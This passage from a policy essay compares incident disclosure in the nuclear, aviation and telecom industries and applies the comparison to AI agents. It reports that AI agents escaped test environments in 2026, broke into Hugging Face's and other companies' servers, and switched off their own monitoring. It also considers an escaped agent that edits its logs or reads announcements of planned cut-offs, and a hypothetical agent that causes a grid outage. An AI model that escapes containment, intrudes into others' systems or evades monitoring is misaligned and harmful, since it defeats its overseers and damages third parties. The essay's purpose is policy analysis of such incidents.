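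The events of 2026 are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. OpenAI disclosed early and published the most, and it is the company California sued. But its agents also carried out the largest known attack, so the state might have sued anyway.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can disclose what their company withholds, at some risk to themselves. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety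 concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

OpenAI's position is stronger than its critics may admit. A company will let outsiders read its transcripts only if it can control what other information they receive. If each researcher decides alone what to share, companies may stop inviting evaluators. OpenAI also can't easily prove its case in public, because doing so could require it to describe the information it wanted to protect.

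Evaluators like METR depend on people inside the company to tell them what to ask for, because an official contact can answer every question truthfully without mentioning an important log. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people within the company who have authority over the matter, but it doesn't list private evaluators among those recipients.

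Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the three shared and how. The effect on their former colleagues depends less on who is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who can't tell what was forbidden will probably avoid some contact that is allowed, and may hesitate to call METR during the next emergency. OpenAI could reduce that harm by telling its staff precisely which kinds of contact are allowed, without publishing anything about the three.

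### Sorting the facts

Most arguments for secrecy justify withholding some facts about an incident but are wrongly applied to the rest. It helps to consider each fact separately and ask who could use it: people trying to protect themselves, an attacker, or those who will later judge what happened.

| Fact | Who could use it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments are wrong, so patients should ring before travelling | Patients | Immediately |
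| Which software versions have a flaw | Operators, but attackers too | With the fix, or a few hours before it |
| Exactly how the agent got in | Mostly attackers, once operators have the fix | Some weeks after the fix |
| When the developer noticed, and when the attack ended | Those who judge the developer, and victims checking their own logs | As soon as the developer has confirmed the times |
| What managers decided after earlier warnings | Those who judge the developer | After an investigation, from records that nobody has altered |

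The difficult decisions involve facts that would help both operators and attackers. The PHP maintainers handled such facts sensibly by first telling the people who could act and setting a time to tell everyone else. Anyone who withholds a fact should be able to name the harm that publishing it would do and the event that will end the danger, such as the release of a fix, an arrest or a bank guarantee. Embarrassment doesn't justify withholding a fact, because no such event will end it.

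Facts the public needs to judge a company can wait longer, but not indefinitely. Arnold and Llerena list the questions they wanted OpenAI to answer in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether anyone had seen similar incidents before. They point out that much of the best early analysis came from outsiders, and some from employees of OpenAI and its rivals, all using public facts. A company that holds everything back until its own investigation ends loses this free help.

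Once the facts are separated in this way, a company can often publish the existence, scope and status of an incident without its method. Hugging Face did so on 16 July, before it knew whose agent had attacked it. Project Zero has gone further since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which company and product are affected and when its disclosure deadline expires, but gives no technical details. It would not have helped attackers if OpenAI had included the missing dates in its first disclosure, or if Google had said in early August that Gemini had got into three companies' servers during a test and that the test was over.

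In a few cases, even the existence of an incident should stay private for a while. A bank should arrange its guarantee before disclosing an incident. Police who are inside a criminal group's network should warn victims one by one. If a single water company can't close a hole in its defences until tonight, naming the company before then invites other attackers. After PHP, it is risky to hint at a flaw in a particular program long before the fix, because AI can use the hint to find the flaw.

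AI incidents add the possibility that the agent reads the announcement. OpenAI's agents could read public web pages, as their use of the German wiki showed. If engineers plan to cut off an escaped agent at a set time, they shouldn't publish that time in advance.

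## What arrangements would inform the public better?

AI companies and governments could borrow some answers from the nuclear, telephone and aviation industries, which have argued for decades about which failures to report, how soon and to whom. Nuclear power stations have to keep many details from saboteurs, yet when an American reactor fails, anyone can usually read about it online by the next day. Telephone companies must report big failures to the US government within two hours, but the public doesn't see those reports.

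### Notices from nuclear plants

At 2:09 a.m. on 23 February 2026, the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey lost its outside electricity supply, and its reactor shut down automatically. At 2:29 the operators declared an "unusual event", the lowest of four emergency classes, and at 3:02 they told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC published their account in its *Event Notification Report for February 24, 2026*, with an update that the emergency had ended at 1:40 p.m.

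The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its rule on immediate reports in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. The current version, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, requires a plant that declares an emergency to first tell state and local authorities, who can protect residents, and then the NRC within an hour. Less serious events have deadlines of one, four or eight hours.

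While an event continues, the plant must also immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", so operators don't need a diagnosis before they report. But under the state AI laws, a developer may need a diagnosis to know whether it must report.

Plants must also report when they lose the ability to detect problems. If a large part of the control room's instruments fails, for example, they have eight hours to tell the NRC. FirstEnergy lost this ability when its alarms froze before the 2003 blackout, and the operators of an AI agent lose it when the agent switches off its own monitoring.

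Nuclear plants correct their notices in public. In the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 13, 2026*, one plant partly retracted a notice about a fault that might have disabled a safety system, because it had since found that its emergency cooling had been operable all along. The retraction and the reason for it appear below the original notice. The NRC also publishes a report when there are no events, so readers can tell a quiet day from a missing report. Its *Event Notification Report for July 16, 2026*, the day Hugging Face announced its break-in, reads "No events found".

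As messages to the public, though, the notices are poor. Hope Creek's is full of jargon such as "Mode 3". It includes a statement that the event had no effect on public health, but no explanation of why the outside supply failed and no time for the next update. The same page carried notices about a stuck shutter on an industrial gauge in Texas and a supervisor in Michigan who had failed a fitness-for-duty test. Journalists and local officials can use such a page, but most of the plant's neighbours would need somebody to explain it.

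### What the industry complained about

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to abolish the notices for events short of an emergency. It argued that the notices distracted staff, repeated what the NRC's on-site inspectors already knew and had never led to prompt action. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) disputes most of this. Plants tell the inspectors voluntarily, so without the rule the NRC might not learn until Monday that a reactor had shut down on Friday night. The NRC has also acted promptly after such an event, deciding within about a day to send a special inspection when two reactors shut down at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland in 2015.

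The complaints about vague wording had more merit. Companies said that words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could" caused strenuous debates, and one estimated that each company evaluates 30 to 40 events a year that turn out not to be reportable. Developers' lawyers will have the same trouble with "materially increased catastrophic risk". Clearer guidance can help. After the NRC endorsed new guidance in 2014, reports in one category fell from hundreds a year to 50 or 60.

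The NRC (2022) later set out a plan to drop six of the requirements. Its draft cost study, *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, estimated that this would save the industry about $4 million over the remaining life of the country's reactors, or less than $3,000 per reactor per year. The estimate probably leaves out much of the time spent debating events that turn out not to count. All six requirements were still in the regulations in July 2026.

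### A number from 1 to 7

Since 1990, countries have also rated nuclear events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident). Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were 7s. Near misses can score up to 3. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The event got a 3 even though nobody was hurt.

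Newspaper readers can easily understand such a scale, and it costs little to run, but it works badly during an accident. Japanese authorities rated Fukushima a 4 the day after the tsunami, a 5 six days later and a 7 after a month. The French regulator had meanwhile called it a 6. People living nearby needed to know whether to leave, and they couldn't work that out from any of these numbers. The American emergency classes are more useful at that stage because each one triggers particular steps, up to advice to shelter or evacuate.

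### Facts first, causes later

After a serious air accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes over the investigation and the job of informing the public. The NTSB doesn't regulate airlines, so it has no regulatory decisions to defend. For the first few days, a board member usually briefs reporters near the site, sharing the facts gathered so far and declining to discuss causes. The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report in about a month and a finding on the probable cause in a year or two.

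On 29 January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Three days later, investigators announced that preliminary data from the control tower showed the helicopter at about 200 feet, while the jet's recorder showed the jet at about 325. They said they couldn't yet explain the difference. On 4 February they revised the helicopter's height to 300 feet and explained that the tower's display rounds to the nearest hundred. Because they hadn't offered a theory about the difference, they only had to correct the figure.

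Companies that take part in an NTSB investigation can't release information about it without the agency's permission. When Boeing gave reporters details in June 2024 of the inquiry into a panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines plane, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the findings. By contrast, OpenAI largely set the terms of the outside investigation after the Hugging Face attack.

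The NTSB's system has drawbacks. An airline can't itself answer even reasonable questions about the accident, and taxpayers fund about 400 staff. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, credits aviation's safety record largely to its habit of analysing past accidents, but also warns that AI is different in important respects. This matters particularly in the first few days, when an escaped agent, unlike a crashed plane, may still be moving and may have edited its logs.

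### Telephone failures that stay confidential

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires US telephone companies to report an outage within two hours of discovering it if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user minutes. The company sends a fuller report within three days and a final one within 30. An outage that cuts off 30,000 people for half an hour just meets the threshold. Engineers can calculate user minutes quickly and with little room for dispute, which is a great advantage over the wording of the AI laws.

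The public could read these reports until 2004, when the FCC extended the rules to mobile networks and made the reports confidential because the Department of Homeland Security feared that terrorists would use them to find weak points. State agencies could not get direct access to them until 2022. Customers can't use the reports to compare companies' reliability, and the FCC publishes findings on only some failures. Its account of AT&T's February 2024 outage came out five months later and revealed that the failure had blocked more than 25,000 attempts to call 911.

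The FCC makes one useful exception during hurricanes, when it publishes daily figures for the share of mobile masts out of action in each county, without each company's data. AI regulators could similarly announce that agents had broken into, say, four hospitals that week through the same booking software, without naming the hospitals.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The research organisation GovAI wants changes to the American and European reporting rules. Each of its seven recommendations faces a fairly obvious objection.

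| Recommendation | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials would drown in trivial reports | Clear guidance can keep the numbers down, as it did in nuclear power |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Models break rules in tests all the time | Count only cases in which a model gets out or defeats its monitoring |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Investigators would see trade secrets and get in the way of repairs | Air investigators handle manufacturers' secrets routinely, and urgent repairs can come first |
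| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | An agent that breaks rules can hide its identity too | Companies can attach the identifier where the agent can't remove it, though criminals running open-weight models won't |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Storage is expensive, and logs contain private conversations | Keep most data briefly, and longer once anyone suspects an incident |
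| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | Companies could escape the consequences by confessing | Waive fines for honest mistakes, but leave victims free to sue |
| Make developers fix failures and share the lessons | The lessons could reveal flaws to attackers | Share them after the fix |

The first two would have made the most difference in 2026, when many agents escaped from tests without injuring anyone. They also have some support elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and counts near misses as incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting compulsory and classes frontier AI as "security-critical", alongside aviation and civil nuclear power. But that regime applies only after a company deploys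 a model, so it could easily have missed an attack that began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

Safe harbours are the hardest to get right. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues for protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If that meant a hospital couldn't sue over its ruined records, the hospital would bear the loss to encourage the developer to report. Aviation's protection is narrower. Pilots and others can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine them for it, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

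*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary American hub for AI incidents, modelled partly on that system. NIST would probably run it, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. Contributors could stay anonymous to everyone but the hub's staff, and the public would see less detail than the government. The hub would suit an employee who had noticed a near miss, but it would be a poor substitute for compulsory reports of break-ins, because the companies with the most to hide could decline to take part.

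None of GovAI's seven recommendations would require anyone to inform the public during an incident. Reliably identifying agents would help most with informing the public, since it could have saved OpenAI and Hugging Face several days in July.

### A short notice, then a full report

Arnold and Llerena propose giving a simple notice first and the details once the incident is over. Nuclear plants already do something similar, sending the NRC a notice within hours and, for most types of event, a much fuller report within 60 days.

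Officials can use the early notices to decide what to watch, even when the notices contain few details. Several nuclear companies told the NRC that these notices have little value because they contain too little to act on, which is true for another plant that wants to avoid the same fault. In January 2015, a snowstorm cut off the outside power to the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, and the reactor shut down. About ten hours later, the plant sent a second notice reporting complications. The NRC's response centre began monitoring the plant, although conditions there hadn't met the criteria for an emergency.

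The proposal needs two additions to be of much use to the public. The full report needs a fixed deadline too, because a company may take months to decide that an incident is over. Someone also has to publish the short notice. A state office could do so the next day, as the NRC does, unless it could state what harm publication would cause and when the danger would end.

### A severity scale for AI

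A published scale would help people who have read about a dozen escaped agents and can't tell which ones mattered. The obvious objection is that companies would argue their incidents down, and that two agencies might announce different numbers, as happened with Fukushima. A scale based on the emergency classes at American reactors would be less exposed to this, because people could apply it without knowing why the agent acted. It might look like this:

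| Level | What people can observe | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent broke its limits but stayed inside the developer's systems | The developer preserves its logs and tells the regulator within days |
| 2 | An agent got into somebody else's systems and has stopped | The developer tells the victim and the regulator that day, and a short public notice follows |
| 3 | An agent is still active outside, or nobody can confirm that it has stopped | The regulator asks every developer to check its logs and warns likely targets |
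| 4 | Life or an essential service is in danger | Emergency agencies warn the public at once |

The Gemini hacks would have been at level 2 by the time Google found out about them. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been at level 3 on 16 July, because nobody could confirm that the unknown agent had stopped, and it hadn't. When two organisations disagree about the level, the higher one could stand until one of them produces evidence for the lower. This would cause some false alarms, but a false alarm at level 3 would mostly mean developers spend an afternoon searching their logs.

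### Should the public wait until the third day?

A slower timetable is also possible. In the first six hours, the developer would preserve its logs and try not to interpret them. By the end of the first day, an independent evaluator would be checking what the model had done. Officials would make the main decisions on the second day, and full public communication would begin on the third.

Much of this is sensible. Companies under pressure settle on a convenient story too early, and a report that separates what people saw from what they inferred is easier to correct. The timetable fits an incident such as a model writing dangerous hacking software that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. The public can do nothing about that in the first two days, and a hasty announcement might send attackers looking for the software.

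Waiting for evaluators to find the cause before warning the public is much too slow once somebody outside is in danger. A patient with an appointment on the second day would have missed the warning. The first warning should depend on whether people are exposed. It doesn't have to include the cause, so the evaluators can take as long as they need to find it.

### Who would do the talking?

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in crises because they already test models and have agreements with the main developers. It also proposes emergency powers, including the power to obtain data quickly, that would start automatically when an incident meets conditions agreed beforehand. ARI similarly argues that any federal version of California's SB 53 would need to let government experts plan for and respond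 to a catastrophe.

Automatic powers make people nervous, and Chatham House accepts that courts would have to limit them and governments would have to be open about using them. An institute may also hesitate to criticise companies if it depends on their goodwill for access to models, though a legal right to the data would reduce that dependence. The institute's experts would do better to advise whoever normally issues warnings than to address the public first, because few residents of a city without power would recognise the institute's name.

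### An outage that may or may not be an AI incident

Suppose a company controls the air conditioners and car chargers in 300,000 homes. It pays the owners to let it switch the devices off when electricity is scarce, and it leaves the timing to an AI agent built on a frontier developer's model. On a hot evening, the agent switches all the devices back on at once. Each home draws about 3 kilowatts, so demand jumps by 900 megawatts in under a minute. Two power lines overload, and at 5:40 p.m. three counties with 1.2 million people lose power.

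The grid operator sees demand jump but not where the jump came from, and the company knows that its devices came on but not why. The agent may have made a mistake, an employee may have entered a wrong setting, or a hacker may have got in. For several hours nobody can be sure that the agent was involved in the outage.

None of this needs to delay the first warning. The state emergency agency could send this to every phone in the three counties:

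"State Emergency Agency: Power is out in Ash, Birch and Cole counties and may stay out all night. Switch off air conditioners and car chargers now so power can return safely. If you rely on medical equipment, go to the nearest fire station. We do not know the cause. The grid operator is leading repairs. The next update is at 7:40 p.m. on 98.1 FM."

The text fits the 360-character limit for American phone alerts. Its main advice is right for all the possible causes, because many appliances coming on at once can knock out a grid that engineers are trying to restart. Someone must arrange generators at the fire stations beforehand. The alert should go out within the hour, while the phone masts still have battery power, and it directs people to the radio because those batteries will run down.

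The table sets out what the public should know at each stage, using the six questions for a first statement.

| | 1 hour | 6 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, and is it continuing? | Power failed at 5:40 p.m. and may stay off all night | Demand jumped just before two lines failed. Power is returning | The company's agent switched on 300,000 homes' devices together. It is now off | A timeline of what each organisation noticed, and when |
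| Who is affected? | Everyone in three counties | 700,000 people without power, and all the company's customers | 40,000 people without power | Power is back everywhere. Other firms that use the agent have paused it |
| What should people do? | Switch off large appliances. Go to a fire station if they rely on medical equipment | Customers should also disconnect the company's controls | Customers should leave the controls disconnected | Customers can reconnect when the company writes to them |
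| What is not known? | The cause | Whether the agent caused the jump, and whether anyone tampered with it | Why the agent did it. Two of five systems show no break-in, and three still need checking | Why the agent did it, with the explanations that remain |
| Who is in charge, and speaks? | The emergency agency, with the grid operator leading repairs | The same | The grid operator on repairs, and an independent investigator on the cause | The investigator |
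| When is the next update? | 7:40 p.m. | 6 a.m. | The next afternoon | A preliminary report within 30 days |
| What stays private? | Unconfirmed theories, and which equipment is vulnerable | How the company sends commands to homes, and the model's name | Details that would help someone repeat the event | Flaws that other firms haven't fixed yet |

The hardest decision comes at six hours, when officials have to choose whether to name the company. The company may not be at fault, and naming it will hurt it. But its customers won't know to disconnect the controls unless they know the warning is about them, and if the agent is at fault, it could cause another surge as the power returns. The company should text its customers directly, and the emergency agency should name the company on the radio while saying that nobody has established the cause.

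The public doesn't need to know who developed the model until the second day, because residents can't do anything with the name. Other electricity companies that use the same agent need a private call that evening, because they can act on the information.

### When an early statement turns out to be wrong

Suppose officials mistakenly announce at 11:40 p.m. that the company has switched off its agent. A backup copy is still running, and at 1:10 a.m. it turns on another 20,000 air conditioners. Hugging Face's first notice could also have led readers to believe, wrongly, that the danger was over.

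The correction should go to the same people through the same channels as the original statement, within minutes. It could read: "At 11:40 p.m. we said the company's automatic system was off. That was wrong. A backup kept running until 1:15 a.m. If you are a customer, switch off your air conditioner at the fuse box." Customers need the last sentence most, and a statement that was mainly an apology could easily omit it. The original statement should stay online with its time and a link to the correction, as the NRC's notices do.

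Officials could have made the mistake less likely with more careful wording. "The company tells us it has switched off its system, and we are checking" would have been true at 11:40 and would have given people a reason to keep their appliances off.

### What present law would produce

In the first hour, Americans might be informed nearly as well as the table suggests. The emergency agency can already send a phone alert, and many electricity companies publish outage maps. But nobody is required to send the alert, and it might leave out what people should do, as many alerts do.

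The grid operator would have to tell the Department of Energy within an hour, because the rules cover uncontrolled losses of 300 megawatts or more that last at least 15 minutes. The department later publishes brief summaries of such events, but these are for people who study the grid and give residents no advice.

The AI's role could stay hidden much longer. The state AI laws make the model's developer responsible for reporting, but the developer may not know that a customer's agent was involved. The outage would count as a catastrophe under those laws only if it caused mass casualties or enormous property damage. A California Assembly summary of SB 53 also describes an exception for harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute". In this case the agent worked through the company's control software and an overloaded grid, so lawyers could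 dispute whether the model materially contributed.

A single injury might be enough to require the developer to report if it resulted from a loss of control of the model, for instance if somebody's breathing machine stopped. The report would only have to be made confidentially, and in California the developer could have up to 15 days to make it.

Europeans would have a somewhat better chance of hearing early. The NIS2 directive covers larger companies that manage electricity demand for others, so the company itself would have to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, and the authorities could then warn the public. But that deadline is still 18 hours after customers needed to know whose controls to disconnect.

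The company running the agent knows within minutes that its devices have done something strange. The developer is the last to find out, so shorter deadlines for developers wouldn't close this gap. A rule like the one for reactors could require the company to phone the grid operator at once about any behaviour it didn't understand, which would give officials what they need for the six-hour statement. The company wouldn't have to admit that it had caused the outage, or even know whether it had.
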